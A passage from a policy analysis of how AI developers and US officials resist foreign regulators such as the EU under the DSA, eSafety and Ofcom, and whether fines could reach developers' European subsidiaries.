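Two comparisons help to separate these explanations. The dispute over the AI Security Institute ended within weeks, while the one over the DSA has lasted well over a year. However, the institute cannot fine anyone, so American officials had less reason to keep fighting. The other comparison is within Musk's companies. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code on general-purpose models while the Commission was pursuing X under the DSA. The conflict over platform rules did not stop the company from accepting safety commitments, at least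 when they were voluntary.

A foreign regulator with power to fine American developers will probably meet resistance whatever its history. A record of policing speech increases that resistance, because developers can then make a constitutional argument and attract allies who would have little interest in a dispute about laboratory tests. The added resistance seems greatest for eSafety, which has ordered the removal of particular posts, and lower for Ofcom. A separate statute that did not regulate lawful answers would reduce it for either agency.

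Most frontier developers would also resist less effectively than 4chan, which told the court it had no presence or operations abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices and paying customers in Europe. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, argues that the American bill would not protect large platforms' European subsidiaries, because authorities could still collect from them within the EU, and the same would be true of an AI developer's subsidiary. The exception would be a developer that released a model's weights for anyone to download and had no staff, assets or customers in the regulator's country.
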